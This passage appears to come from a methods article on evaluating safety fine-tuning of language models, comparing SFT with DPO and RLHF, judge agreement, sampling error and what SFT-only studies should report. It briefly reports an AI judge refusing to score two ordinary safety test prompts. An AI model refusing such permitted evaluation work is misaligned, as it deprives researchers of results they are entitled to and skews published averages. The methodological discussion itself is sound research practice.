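| SFT, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% |
| SFT on preferred responses | 11.2% | 25.6% |

GPT-4 and human judgements rank the models identically, but the human figures are about twice as high. GPT-4 would therefore be a reasonable judge for choosing among these models, but not for estimating how often they cause harm. Similarly, SFT can produce the same ranking as PPO but misestimate how often harm occurs.

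Each study also has two sources of random error, the choice of test prompts and the training run. Janiak and colleagues resampled their test prompts to get confidence intervals, but these don't show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again. Menezes and colleagues enlarged their safety test from 16 requests to 218 because 16 are too few to distinguish a rate of 94% from one of 75%. Their result of no refusals in 16 attempts is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 17%.

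### What to report when only SFT is affordable

A study that uses only SFT can still be useful to people interested in RLHF if it reports enough for them to judge the gap:

- It should call the method SFT on preferred responses throughout, including in the title and abstract, and say what safety training the starting model had.
- It should say who wrote the responses, and count the pairs in which one response complies with a harmful request and the other refuses. It should also report how often labellers preferred each.
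- Alongside the learning rate and number of passes, it should give the KL divergence from the starting model and the change in reward. A public reward model can supply the second figure without further training.
- It should include the run on rejected responses, with several seeds for the main comparisons.
- It should test harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and check a sample of the automated judgements by hand.

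Checking automated scores can change a headline figure. After safety SFT, an automated rule found that Menezes and colleagues' final model had failed to refuse 6 of 218 harmful requests. They read the six responses and found only one real failure. On another test, the AI judge refused to score two of that test's six safety prompts, whichever model had answered them, and the published averages excluded those prompts without disclosure.

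Researchers should name the training method they used when they state their conclusions. Reddy and colleagues, for example, can say that filtering the Tülu 3 instruction data lowered attack success after SFT in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Extending that claim to models that go on to RLHF would require applying identical RLHF to models trained on the filtered and the full data, then checking whether the difference in attack success remains. Reddy and colleagues have released the filtered dataset and a tool for changing how much of the data to remove, so another group could run that test.
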